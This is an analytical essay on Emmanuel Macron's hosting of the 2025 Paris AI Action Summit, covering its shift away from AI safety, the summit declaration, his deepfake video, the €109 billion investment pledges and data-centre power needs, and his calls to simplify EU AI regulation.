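# Emmanuel Macron as Host of the February 2025 Paris AI Action Summit

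## How Macron came to host the summit, and how he promoted it

Emmanuel Macron, President of France since 2017, hosted the AI Action Summit, an international meeting on artificial intelligence, at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Narendra Modi, the prime minister of India, co-chaired it. The summit was the third in a series, after one hosted by Britain at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and one hosted by South Korea and Britain in Seoul in May 2024. Macron used the summit to argue that Europe should build AI faster, using French nuclear electricity and under simpler rules, and he announced €109 billion of private investment in France.

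Macron already had a record on AI to show the visitors he wanted to attract. In 2018 he launched a national AI strategy covering research, training and the spread of AI through the economy. That same year, a commission under the mathematician Cédric Villani recommended putting public money into AI research. The AI Action Summit's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* puts spending under the strategy at €2.5 billion and lists four research institutes, 300 funded doctorates and a public supercomputer, Jean Zay, among the results. The press kit is promotional, and its figures need some care. One page counts more than 1,000 French AI start-ups that have raised money, but two pages later the figure is 590 start-ups (for 2023). The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) gives 600.

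### From Bletchley Park to Paris

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, called the November 2023 Bletchley Park meeting so that governments could agree on the dangers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in a declaration that acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and singled out cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. The UK government's announcement of the agreement, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), also named France as host of the next in-person summit, a year later, with a small virtual one in Korea in between. France agreed to host what was then planned as a summit about risk. A spokesperson for the Élysée, the French presidency, said France would be happy to do it and welcomed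 the work begun at Bletchley to "analyse, understand and respond to the risks" of certain frontier models.

Accounts differ on when France offered to host the summit. *From Safety To Action* (Neuillé, 2025) places the offer right after the Seoul summit. Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy for the summit, told the Washington AI Network podcast (2024) that France volunteered partly because of a report on AI that she and her colleagues gave Macron in March 2024. The British announcement of 1 November 2023 rules out both versions. It fits better with Bouverot's statement to French deputies on 5 February 2025 that Macron himself had decided to hold the summit more than a year earlier, following Bletchley (minutes in Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 31*, 2025).

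The AI Seoul Summit took place before the Paris summit, on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders met by video and digital ministers met in person. The UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* lists the hosts' three priorities as safety, innovation and inclusivity. AI safety means work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, including misuse, accidents and loss of human control. The main results were still about safety. According to the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit 2024*, companies from North America, Asia, Europe and the Middle East agreed to safety commitments, and governments launched an international network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models.

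Korea had dropped "safety" from its summit's title before France did, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024) pointed out that July. Carnegie thought France had good reason to go further, since many governments worried most about missing the benefits of AI, and openness and innovation would inspire them more than a focus on future risks would.

Bouverot gave Washington AI Network two reasons for putting "action" in the summit's new name. She said that talk of safety tends to dwell on risks, which keeps people from being "on the front foot", and that after two summits governments should show they are "not just meeting to meet". Only the first is really a reason to drop "safety", since a summit that turned the Seoul promises into binding tests would also have been action. Bouverot came close to saying so herself. She wanted no more voluntary commitments, and argued that common standards should replace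 them, with companies publishing how they measure up. That is a respectable safety argument for the new name, and the summit's results can be judged against it.

It is harder to establish whether Macron personally picked the word "action". Pope Francis, in the Vatican's *Message of the Holy Father to the President of Republic of France* (2025), praised him because he "chose to devote the Summit to action", but a courtesy letter to a host is weak evidence of who had the idea. Bouverot said "we", which leaves Macron's own part unclear. Macron did adopt the word, writing in his editorial for the AI Action Summit press kit, "This Summit is focused on action."

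Macron took on the summit, and in March 2024, according to AFNU (2025), a French association that supports the United Nations, he put Bouverot in charge of organising it. An engineer by training, she chairs the board of the École normale supérieure, a leading French university, and had co-chaired the commission behind the March report. From the summer of 2024, five envoys working under her ran preparatory groups, with more than 700 participants, on public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance.

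The group on trust, under the envoy Guillaume Poupard, handled safety along with disinformation, ethics and discrimination. The organisers called safety and security "central to trust" and promised to work on cyberattacks and the malicious use of AI, and to take stock of the commitments companies had already made. Safety had been the whole subject of the Bletchley summit and was now part of one theme in five. Neuillé is right that it was no longer the central pillar, and safety researchers complained about the change. France still announced its own equivalent of an AI safety institute, INESIA, on 3 February, a week before the summit.

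India's role grew in stages. It sat on the steering committee, took part in all five groups and co-chaired the one on governance. The French minister Clara Chappaz announced only on 15 January 2025 that India would co-chair the whole summit, according to Firstpost's *Modi, Macron, Musk & Trump* (2025). Macron (2025) explained the choice from the stage by saying that he and Modi both believed in AI at the service of humanity, according to *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*. He was more concrete in Entrepreneur India's *A ‘Third Way’ in AI Innovation Says French President*, where he told an Indian interviewer that India is "a training superpower" that produces more than a million engineers a year.

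That headline's "third way" matches the French and European path Bouverot described to the deputies, distinct from the American and Chinese ones, with smaller, open models for specific uses. Sylvia Malinbaum, who heads research on India and South Asia at IFRI, a French institute of international relations, adds that the two leaders share "values of independence and strategic autonomy". At a time of strained relations with both Beijing and Washington, this seems to explain the partnership better than a shared faith in humanity, since Macron could have shared that with the leaders of most countries.

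### Two days at the Grand Palais

Macron hosted more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, whereas Sunak had capped Bletchley at 100 people from 30 countries. Laura Caroli observes in *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, that the size made consensus much harder to reach but helped France attract interest and investment. Bouverot had openly told the deputies that the summit had a clear economic objective, to put France and Europe on the world map of AI.

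The first day was a forum for companies, researchers, campaigners and artists. Macron closed it with a speech and then gave a dinner at the Élysée for heads of state and government and the chief executives of major AI companies. On the second day, he invited Modi to open the leaders' session (Embassy of India in Paris, *Prime Minister co-chairs AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). JD Vance, the US vice-president, attacked European regulation in his speech there and left before Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke.

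At the summit, governments launched a platform and incubator for "public interest AI", meaning shared datasets, open tools, computing power and training that countries without big AI companies could use. France, Germany, Finland, Slovenia, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria, Morocco and India founded it. The BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel* put the new partnership at $400 million. Bruno Fuchs, who chaired the deputies' hearing, had cited €2.5 billion over five years for the planned foundation, roughly six times as much. France also launched a coalition for sustainable AI. Participants welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use at the International Energy Agency and agreed to create a network of observatories to track AI's effects on jobs.

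### The declaration and the two refusals

On 11 February the Élysée published the summit declaration, a non-binding statement of six paragraphs on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Its signatories set themselves six priorities:

- wider access to AI, to narrow digital divides
- AI that is open, transparent, ethical, safe and trustworthy
- innovation without concentration of the market
- good effects on work
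- sustainability
- better coordinated international governance

In the fifth paragraph, which covers safety, the signatories commend Bletchley and Seoul, "note" the voluntary commitments that companies made, and promise to keep addressing AI's risks to the integrity of information. CSIS therefore exaggerates slightly in suggesting that the concept of AI safety disappeared from the official documents. But the paragraph contains no new commitments on frontier models, and none of the standards for testing them that Bouverot had presented as the alternative to voluntary promises. Biotechnology and cyberattacks, two of the three concerns singled out at Bletchley, are not mentioned.

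Published counts of the signatories vary. The Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive pour la population* (2025) lists 60: 58 countries, including the Vatican, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. Caroli's total of 61 countries and blocs is one too many by that list. An English version, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), has 73 entries because it adds 13 organisations, from UNESCO to the AI company Hugging Face. It also lists Estonia twice and omits Cambodia, but these errors cancel out, leaving 58 country entries.

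China signed the text, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. A British spokesperson told the *Financial Times*, as quoted by Caroli, that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Another, speaking for Prime Minister Keir Starmer, said only that Britain signs what is in its national interest, as Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters. The US government gave no immediate explanation, but Caroli writes that it reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

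The declaration's restriction to civilian uses of AI cannot fully explain the British objection, because a footnote describes the restriction as the practice of the earlier summits, and Britain ran the first of those and co-hosted the second. Britain more likely objected to how little the declaration said about dangerous capabilities, although the spokesperson did not say so explicitly. If so, Macron had little room to satisfy both Britain and the United States with one text. Adding more on security might have persuaded Britain to sign, but the text would still have contained the passages that reportedly put off the United States, and he and Modi had built their broad coalition on those passages. Macron got twice as many countries to sign as Sunak had, but not the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based. The Élysée said that more countries might still sign in the hours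 after the event.

### The deepfake montage

Macron had begun his own publicity for the summit on Sunday 9 February, the day before it opened, by posting a video on Instagram, X and TikTok. The video starts with deepfakes, AI-generated clips that put his face on other people's bodies. Fortune's *Deepfake videos of Emmanuel Macron dancing, rapping and acting emerge online* (2025), a report by the news agency AFP, describes him dancing to the 1980s hit "Voyage Voyage", appearing in a French spy comedy and rapping as the performer Nekfeu. In another clip he gives a hair tutorial. Other people had made these videos, and such clips had circulated on French social media for months.

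Then the real Macron appears in a suit and tie. He says "Nicely done" and adds that it made him laugh. "More seriously", he says that AI can change healthcare, energy and life in society, and that France and Europe must be at the heart of this revolution. The montage ends with him as the television hero MacGyver, which he says is "definitely me".

The post succeeded as publicity. It had more than 73,000 likes on Instagram by that afternoon, and the BBC's *Macron shares his deepfakes for AI summit attention* reported millions of views across the three accounts. The BBC also quoted experts who disliked it. Paul McKay, an analyst at the consultancy Forrester, said that normalising deepfakes makes it harder to tell what is real. Richard Whittle of Salford Business School welcomed the attention to the threat but feared that showing how easy the technique is would encourage more people, including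 scammers, to use it. Philip Howard, who heads the International Panel on the Information Environment, was milder. He called the video playful and said such videos often come out when the guidelines on public communication are unclear.

One fair reply to McKay and Whittle is that a deepfake does its damage when viewers take it for real, and Macron appeared on screen to tell viewers what they had just watched. The clips were also absurd and already in circulation. By laughing at fakes of himself, he may have taught more people what the technology can do than any official warning would. But AFP noticed that some people thought his Instagram account had been hacked. They doubted that the post itself was genuine, which is close to the confusion McKay had in mind. A few comments prove very little, though, and neither report includes any measurement of what viewers believed.

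Macron had sounded much sterner about deepfakes four months earlier. The BBC quotes him telling the magazine *Variety* in October 2024 that they "can be a form of harassment" for some people. The montage is consistent with that view, because harassment depends on the target being unwilling, and Macron was sharing jokes about himself from his own accounts.

Two other remarks from the same interview are more awkward for him. He said that deepfakes "can disinform, which can upset our democracies", and that the law should make the people who disseminate them responsible for moderating them. In February he disseminated deepfakes himself, to millions. The label was his own appearance in the video, which is lost if someone cuts out a single clip. He also consented only to the use of his own face, while the songs, the film scene and the hair tutorial were other people's performances. The following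 evening, at the Grand Palais, he promised to go on defending copyright. Neither the BBC nor AFP mentions whether anyone had asked the performers.

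## The €109 billion and "plug, baby, plug"

The speech in which Macron promised to defend copyright was mostly a pitch to investors. According to the official transcript, Macron said at the Grand Palais on 10 February 2025 that French and foreign companies were confirming €109 billion of private investment in France "for the years to come". He argued that they had chosen well because France had the people, land and electricity, and would now add speed.

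Macron said that France trains 40,000 data scientists specialised in AI each year and will increase that to 100,000. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a page by Business France, the state agency that courts foreign investors, gives the same numbers but for everyone "trained in AI", a much looser category, and lists 100,000 as a target for 2030. Macron also said the government and the regions had identified 35 sites for data centres.

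Macron called electricity the most important asset. Nuclear plants, he said, produce more than 75% of French electricity, which is low in carbon and "pilotable", meaning that operators can raise or lower output as needed. France also produces more than it uses, and had exported 90 terawatt-hours the year before. In the line that made the headlines, he said that a "good friend" across the ocean was saying "drill, baby, drill", but in France "there is no need to drill, it's just 'plug, baby, plug'". Hallam (2025), in *Macron says France will apply 'Notre Dame strategy' on AI*, took the friend to be Donald Trump, who had used the slogan to promise more American oil and gas. The joke contrasts fuel that still has to be extracted with clean power that Macron said France already had: "Electricity is available, you can plug, it's ready."

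Macron admitted that Europeans are "most of the time too slow" and said investors had told him so again that day. He proposed a "Notre-Dame de Paris strategy" of setting a deadline, streamlining procedures, putting somebody in charge and delivering. It was named for the cathedral, which France rebuilt and reopened less than six years after the 2019 fire. He promised this approach for data-centre permits, along with simpler European rules.

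The comparison slightly overstates what the state can do. Notre-Dame was a single building that the state already owned, donors had paid for the work, and hardly anyone objected to rebuilding it. A data centre has a private owner, needs a very large power connection and has neighbours who may not want it. A president can cut the paperwork for such a project, but he can't put one person in charge of all of it.

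### How far 90 terawatt-hours go

A data centre that draws 1 gigawatt all year uses about 8.8 terawatt-hours, so 90 terawatt-hours would power about ten of them. That looked like plenty in February 2025, when the largest project on Macron's list was a single campus of up to 1 gigawatt.

But 90 terawatt-hours is a yearly total, and data centres draw power hour by hour. The surplus averages about 10 gigawatts but is much smaller on a cold January evening, when millions of electric heaters are on, than on a mild, windy night. Neighbouring countries already buy the exported power and would have to replace it, and France itself will need more electricity as its cars, heating and factories give up oil and gas. Macron did say that the data centres would come on top of what French homes and companies need, but he was describing their needs at the time.

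The biggest problem with Macron's use of "plug" is the grid connection. *Rencontres des Centres de données* (2026), a stocktaking published in January 2026 by the Ministère chargé de l'Intelligence artificielle et du Numérique, lists five "fast track" sites that could each get a connection of more than 700 megawatts within three to four years. So even at the quickest of the big sites, the electricity was not "ready" in Macron's sense, because the line to deliver it had yet to be built, though the power itself may exist.

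By then developers were seeking 28.6 gigawatts in total, which at full load would use about 250 terawatt-hours a year, nearly three times the exports Macron had cited. This is an upper limit, because developers request more than they end up building and data centres rarely run at full load. The 5.8 gigawatts that already had a site and a connection commitment are a better guide to future demand. At full load they would use about 51 terawatt-hours a year, more than half of the exported surplus.

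### What the €109 billion contained

Macron reached €109 billion by adding up what companies and foreign funds said they would invest over several years. None of it was French public spending. Stargardter, writing for Reuters, listed the main pledges. Fortune's *UAE to invest billions of euros in France* (2025) gives the French presidency's range for the largest pledge, from the United Arab Emirates. Managers, a Tunisian business magazine, breaks down the pledge from Brookfield, a Canadian asset manager.

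| Investor | Amount | Purpose and terms |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | €30–50 billion | AI campus of up to 1 gigawatt |
| Brookfield | €20 billion by 2030 | AI projects, including €15 billion for data centres |
| Fluidstack (AI cloud company) | €10 billion in a first phase | Nuclear-powered supercomputer, to operate by 2026 |
| Amazon | €6 billion by 2031 | Cloud infrastructure; includes over €1.2 billion pledged in May 2024 |
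| Digital Realty (data-centre landlord) | up to €6 billion | Data centres around Paris and in Marseille |
| Apollo (asset manager) | $5 billion | First tranche for AI-related energy investments |
| Equinix (data-centre operator) | €630 million | Part of a €750 million plan for 11 data centres |
| Mistral AI (French AI company) | no figure | "Largest supercomputer in Europe" |

The listed pledges total about €97 billion if the UAE is counted at €50 billion and Amazon at the full €6 billion, or about €73 billion if the UAE is counted at €30 billion and Amazon at only its earlier €1.2 billion. The list is partial, but pledges too small to mention are unlikely to fill a €36 billion gap. Macron's total therefore probably counts the UAE at or near the top of its range, which makes nearly half of the €109 billion one investor's upper estimate.

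The pledges also varied in how firm and how new they were. Fluidstack had signed a memorandum of understanding, which is a statement of intent. Amazon had made part of its promise nine months earlier at Choose France, the annual summit where Macron receives foreign investors, so the AI summit did not bring in that part of the money.

### Was it France's Stargate?

Macron told his audience that the sum was "at the right scale" next to recent American announcements, and "exactly the same if we compare France to the US, as a market". The day before, according to Managers, he had compared it by name with Stargate, the data-centre project that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced with Trump in January 2025. Stargate was worth about $500 billion over four years, according to a record of the Assemblée nationale.

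At the exchange rate of the day, €109 billion was $112 billion, or 22% of Stargate. France has about 68 million people, 20% of the US population of about 340 million, so Macron was right on a per-person basis. Relative to GDP, he undersold the pledges. *Financing Infrastructure for a Competitive European AI* (2025), from the Paris think tank Groupe d'études géopolitiques, puts French GDP at about 10% of US GDP, which would make $50 billion the proportionate sum, less than half of what France had been pledged.

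The comparison is less favorable to France when timing is taken into account. Stargate's money was to be spent over four years, while Brookfield's pledge ran to 2030 and Amazon's to 2031. Spread evenly over six years, the French pledges come to about $19 billion a year, or 15% of Stargate's $125 billion. That is below France's population as a percentage of the US population, but still above the equivalent figure for GDP.

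A bigger problem is that Macron compared everything pledged to France with a single American project, Stargate. The think tank notes that the largest American technology companies had spent more than 100 billion on data centres and computing in 2024 alone, before Stargate existed. If the comparison is with the United States "as a market", it should include that spending, and Macron's claim fails. The think tank's own target for France was €200–250 billion, about twice what Macron had announced, as the French share of a European effort to hold 16% of the world's AI computing power by 2030.

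### What became of the pledges

The UAE-backed campus is planned for Fouju, a village of 650 people between Paris and Fontainebleau. Terra Daily's *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears*, an AFP report from June 2026, gives the cost as €50 billion. The backers are the Emirati investment fund MGX, the French public investment bank Bpifrance, Mistral and the American chip designer Nvidia. They plan 11 buildings, each 20 metres high, and expect to complete the first phase in 2028.

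The regional environmental authority called the scale of the campus "extraordinary" and estimated its consumption at around 850 megawatts. At that rate, the campus would use about 7.4 terawatt-hours a year, a twelfth of the exports Macron boasted of. (AFP equates this with 200,000 typical French homes, but that works out to some 37,000 kilowatt-hours per home a year, several times normal household use.) Blot reports in *Réduire l'empreinte environnementale et climatique d'un méga centre de données* that opponents had filed six appeals against the project by 23 October 2026. The Notre-Dame approach is getting its hardest test at Fouju, one of the government's five fast-track sites, where the state can speed up its own decisions on the campus but residents can still challenge them.

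In June 2026 Brookfield raised its commitment from €20 billion to €30 billion, to cover a site near Cambrai in northern France and a new one at Escaudain, another of the five fast-track sites. EY's *Etude d'impact économique, social et environnemental de la filière des datacenters* (2025) assumed that only 400 of the 1,000 megawatts planned at Cambrai would be installed by 2030.

The best evidence on the other pledges is the ministry's January 2026 stocktaking, which gives no project-by-project results. It covers 13 developers who had made announcements at the AI summit or at two Choose France events. The ministry reported that more than 75% of them, meaning at least ten, had secured a site or were doing so. That leaves up to three with no site in view a year after the summit. The ministry named none of the 13, so we can't tell from its count whether Fluidstack, which had given the earliest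 date, was among those with a site. It also mentioned no withdrawals, though it had little reason to publicise any.

The number of sites had grown from Macron's 35 to 63, and developers had secured 26. A state task force that includes the grid operator RTE was helping 52 companies. The 5.8 gigawatts with connection commitments fall within the 5 to 6 gigawatts that Groupe d'études géopolitiques had set as a minimum for France. But the think tank wanted that capacity by 2028, and a large site connected three or four years after January 2026 will miss that date.

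All of this is progress towards building, and a year is not long for projects of this size. But the ministry reported only sites and megawatts, and gave no figure for how much of the €109 billion had been spent.

### Another €93 billion at Versailles

That question was still unsettled on 1 June 2026, when France announced 71 foreign projects worth €93 billion and more than 15,600 jobs at the ninth Choose France summit in Versailles. Macron said this exceeded the €87 billion total from the previous eight years, according to Brussels Signal's *France lands record €93 billion in foreign investment* (2026).

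Most of the money was for data centres. Reuters' *Factbox-Major investment pledges at Choose France summit* lists SoftBank, the Japanese group and a partner in Stargate, first, with a plan for 5 gigawatts. Its initial €45 billion would pay for 3.1 gigawatts in the Hauts-de-France region by 2031. *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the whole plan could reach €75 billion. The €93 billion must count only the first phase, since the full sum and the other pledges on the Reuters list would exceed it by more than €20 billion. Nebius, a Dutch-based AI cloud company, promised more than €8 billion to turn a former Bridgestone site into a 240-megawatt computing centre.

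Macron called these "confirmed investments", but the list included about €7.5 billion from MGX and Bpifrance for a second site they had yet to choose, and up to €4 billion of "potential" investment from the Emirati group Phoenix.

The amounts are also hard to compare. Fouju comes to almost €60 billion per gigawatt, Nebius to at least €33 billion, SoftBank to about €15 billion and Phoenix to about €8 billion. Land and construction costs can hardly explain differences that large. Presumably some investors count the chips, which are the most expensive part of an AI data centre and need replacing every few years, while others count only the buildings and power supply. A headline total combines both kinds of figure, so gigawatts are a better measure of what France would get.

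If none of SoftBank's 5 gigawatts were already included in January's 5.8 gigawatts, the two together would use about 95 terawatt-hours a year at full load, slightly more than the electricity surplus Macron cited in his speech.

### The objections and the government's reply

Two weeks after Versailles, as France hosted the G7, Stanciuc took up Bloomberg's point that much of Macron's case for France as an AI power rests on money and infrastructure he does not control. SoftBank or MGX can slow down, scale back or go elsewhere, and Macron would have no say. *Souveraineté numérique* (2026), a report from EGE, a Paris school of economic intelligence, blurs the distinction between announced and secured investment. It cites a United Nations count of $69 billion in data-centre investment "announced" in France in nine months, then describes the €109 billion as "mobilised".

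The economy minister, Roland Lescure, has answered that the government made sure announcements turned into action by offering land, simpler procedures and support. The January figures partly support this claim. Macron could add that the plan relies on private money by design, because investors bear most of the loss if a project fails, and that Stargate also runs on money the American president does not control. Both points seem right to me, but they only defend the method and leave the size of the eventual investment as uncertain as before.

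Foreign ownership is a separate concern. The Institut Thomas More (2025), a think tank, reviewed Macron's digital policy since 2017 and found many scattered initiatives, no coherent strategy, and growing dependence on others. But Anne Le Hénanff, the minister for AI, calls the data centres "a victory for our digital sovereignty". A data centre on French soil is under French law, pays French taxes and depends on the French grid, which gives the state some control that it would not have over servers in Texas. However, the owner decides who rents the computing power and at what price, and the chips are mostly American. Fouju, whose backers include Bpifrance and Mistral, therefore raises less concern than a site that SoftBank develops and operates itself.

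The most concrete objections concern energy and land. *Tout le monde déteste les data centers (et l'IA)* (Celnik, 2026), published in a radical ecology review, counts 80 French projects that would consume as much power as 18 nuclear reactors produce. That figure does not look exaggerated, since the 28.6 gigawatts in the ministry's own release would require more than 18 reactors. GreenVoice's petition *Non au projet de DataCenter de Fouju (77) !* is less reliable, since its figure of 1,400 megawatts for Fouju is two-thirds above the environmental authority's estimate.

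At Fouju, the local group FNE 77 objects to 613 backup generators, which need regular testing, and to 680 cooling systems that it fears will release "forever chemicals". Its head, Jean-François Dupont, accepts that France needs data centres, "but not monsters like this one". The group also doubts the project's economic value, and the job figures give some support to that doubt. The backers promise 300 to 500 jobs for €50 billion, while at Versailles Amazon promised more than 3,000 permanent jobs for €400 million of warehouses.

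Jobs are a poor measure of a data centre, though, because its product is computing power. The village's mayor, Jonathan Wochenmayer, has an annual budget of €650,000 and expects the campus to bring in millions of euros a year. He notes that it would be 2.8 kilometres from the village and bring less traffic than the alternatives for the land. That may well be a good bargain for one village, but Celnik's point is about what 80 such projects would do to the country's electricity.

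### The appeal of December 2026

By the end of 2026 Macron was asking Europeans to invest more of their own money. The Élysée's *Sommet des Tech Creators* (2026) describes a meeting of European leaders and companies that he and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, chaired at his official residence on 2 December. Eight companies led it: Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens. Mistral and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, plan to build AI computing infrastructure together, and four of the companies want a joint centre for designing industrial chips.

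These details come from *马克龙：欧洲必须参与AI竞争，不能只做中美技术的消费者* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), which also gives the presidency's figures. Thirty further European projects were worth a little over €3 billion in total, about a thirtieth of the foreign pledges at Versailles. The presidency estimated that the eight largest projects could add as much as €150 billion a year to European GDP by 2030 to 2035, but it did not explain how it arrived at that figure, so there is no reason to rely on it yet.

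Seven countries, including France, Germany and Poland, joined the European Commission in launching a research laboratory that combines public computing capacity with private investment, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Public resources play a larger role in the laboratory than in the €109 billion.

The next day Macron returned to the Grand Palais for Adopt AI, a business conference that grew out of the 2025 summit. He said Europe had to compete unless it wanted to be a mere consumer of American and Chinese technology, and that the winners would be those who adopted AI quickly and widely. Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026) reported that he called for more public and private investment. He told the companies there that it was "a stupidity" to stop hiring young people because a model can do the work, since in ten years they will need the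 seniors those juniors would have become (Stanciuc, 2026, *Macron says refusing to hire young people because of AI is ‘stupidity’*). In February 2025 he had offered investors 100,000 newly trained people a year, who will need entry-level jobs.

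## Macron's calls to simplify European AI regulation

Besides land and electricity, Macron had offered investors simpler European rules. The most prominent existing rules are in the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The law firm Cooley's guide *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains that the Act binds companies that make, import or distribute AI systems for the EU market and organisations that use them, wherever they are based. Riskier uses are subject to stricter duties. The Act bans some uses outright, such as social scoring, which rates people by their behaviour. Makers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort CVs, mark exams or assess loan applications, must control the risks, document how the system works and allow for human oversight. Companies must also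 label AI-generated content. Developers of general-purpose models, like those behind ChatGPT, must document the model and respect copyright, whatever the model is used for. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks.

### The complaint of 2023

Macron's first objection to the Act was about general-purpose models. On 17 November 2023, with the text still under negotiation, he told a start-up event in Paris by video message that regulation should be "controlled, not punitive". It should cover "the uses, rather than the technologies themselves", he said, according to Manila Bulletin's *France's Macron warns against 'punitive' AI regulation* (2023). The same model can write poems and screen job applicants, so a law on uses places no obligations on the developer until somebody puts the model to a risky use. This leaves a gap when a model can help someone carry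 out a cyberattack, because an attacker will ignore any rule about uses and the developer is in the best position to discover the danger before release.

In early December, negotiators agreed on a text that kept duties for the models themselves. Macron criticized it in Toulouse on 11 December. Brussels Signal's *EU's AI regulation framework 'not a good idea', Macron says* (2023) presented his remarks as a rejection of the whole plan to regulate AI. His criticism is narrower in the longer quotation in Futu News. He said Europe could choose to regulate faster and harder than its main competitors, but would then "regulate something we're no longer producing or inventing, which is never a good idea".

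Macron feared that Europe would end up with the world's strictest rules on these models. He said Europeans were already "very far from the Chinese and the Americans" and that British competitors would escape the restrictions. If Europe lost its pioneers because of the law, he argued, it would have to reconsider it. He also had a French company to consider, Mistral, which builds such models.

Margrethe Vestager, the EU's competition chief, defended the Act later in December 2023. She agreed that it must avoid "regulatory over-reach" and leave room for research, according to Slashdot's *EU Competition Chief Defends AI Act After Macron's Attack* (2023). She and Macron disagreed about whether it had gone too far, and neither could yet know, because nobody had been required to comply with it.

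### Two speeches in two days

"If we regulate before we innovate, we won't have any innovation of our own," Macron told France 2 television on Sunday 9 February 2025, according to the New York Times report *Macron Pitches Lighter Regulation to Fuel A.I. Boom in Europe* (2025). But he accepted that some regulation was necessary, for instance to protect intellectual property.

The next evening, at the Grand Palais, Macron told investors that Europe would simplify. He and the European Commission use "simplify" to mean cutting, delaying or merging regulatory duties and permit procedures. In the official transcript, he says Europe has "to synchronize with the rest of the world". The New York Times and Context's *AI summit* (2025) have "resynchronize", which may well be correct, since the transcript also has "tips" where he plainly meant "chips" in a promise about manufacturing.

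Both reports left out the rest of Macron's sentence, which matters more than the prefix. He went on to list what Europe should synchronise, including authorisations and clinical trials, "in all the different sectors", and added, "Our key issue is about timing." He was talking about how long Europe takes to approve things. He never named the AI Act, and he promised to keep protecting children and human creativity.

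Macron's listeners still had reason to think of the AI Act, since he applied his Notre-Dame approach to the authorisation of AI products as well as to data centres. Computer Weekly reported that Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, said at the same event that industry was right to complain of "too much overlapping regulation".

PubAffairs Bruxelles' *REPLAY* summarises Macron's 11 February speech to governments as three messages: rapid innovation, trust and international governance. He warned that without trust, some sectors would refuse to adopt AI and in a few years many citizens would be saying "We do not want this". He asked for a framework to protect privacy and prevent the use of AI for "mass control or destruction", according to The Express Tribune's *France's Macron calls for equal access to AI for all nations* (2025).

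There is some doubt about who said the best-known line from that day, "We need these rules for AI to move forward". Oman Observer's *AI development 'needs rules', says Macron* (2025) and the Chinese news agency Xinhua, on the Belt and Road Portal, both credit Macron. But Agence Europe's *AI Summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress* puts a version of the quotation directly after a sentence about Modi and follows it with "he insisted", which seems to attribute it to Modi.

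The remark was almost certainly Macron's. Oman Observer places it shortly after Vance's speech, whereas USISPF's *Paris AI Action Summit* (2025) records that Modi gave the opening address. The remark also fits the third message in the PubAffairs summary. Agence Europe probably put the quotation in the wrong paragraph.

### Do the two messages conflict?

Read literally, Macron's calls for simpler regulation and for rules on AI do not conflict. He spoke to investors about slow procedures, and to governments about what nobody should do with AI and how countries should agree on it. A government can issue a data-centre permit in six months and still forbid mass surveillance. The phrase "these rules" also referred to international governance, which has little to do with Europe's permit procedures.

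Macron's strongest argument is that fewer and clearer rules may protect people better than a long, complicated set, if people use only the technology they trust and small companies can follow only the rules they understand. Philippe Aghion, a Nobel laureate in economics who co-chaired the French AI commission with Bouverot, made part of this argument at the Adopt AI conference in November 2025. He said that large incumbents know how to navigate regulations and new entrants do not. A complicated rule can therefore shield a large American company from European competitors.

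Macron told the same conference that simplification would "dismantle the tariffs we inflicted on our own economies", according to Science|Business. He said the best simplification would be a real single digital market and a "28th regime", an optional EU-wide company law that start-ups could choose instead of dealing with 27 national ones. Neither measure would remove any safeguards from the AI Act.

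His France 2 slogan is harder to fit into this case because it puts innovation first and regulation afterwards. A rule protects nobody until it applies, however clear it is. Synchronising Europe's AI law, rather than its permits, with the United States would also mean dropping much of the Act, because the United States had no comparable federal law. Macron's two messages are therefore compatible only if simplification keeps in force the protections on which he said trust depends.

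### Vance and the consumer groups

Vance objected to the content of European law. According to The Journal, he told the summit that "excessive regulation" could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", and he wanted international rules that foster AI rather than stifle it. He named the AI Act, the EU's data protection law (the GDPR) and the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, and complained about European investigations into Google, Meta and X.

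Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, welcomed JD Vance's speech. The institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* describes the speech as a rejection of Europe's habit of regulating before harm occurs. Thierer also argued that the EU's model had already held back investment in AI, according to Nextgov's *Vance calls for more open AI policy at Paris summit* (2025). In the same article, Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, responded that "the stakes are too high to shrug off the risks" when AI helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a public service.

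Thierer may be right about older European laws, but the AI Act could have done little damage by the time Vance spoke. Its first bans had applied for nine days, and the duties on high-risk systems were a year and a half away. Companies can hold back investment because they expect a law, as Macron feared in 2023, but that effect is much weaker and hard to separate from the effects of Europe's shortage of capital and computing power.

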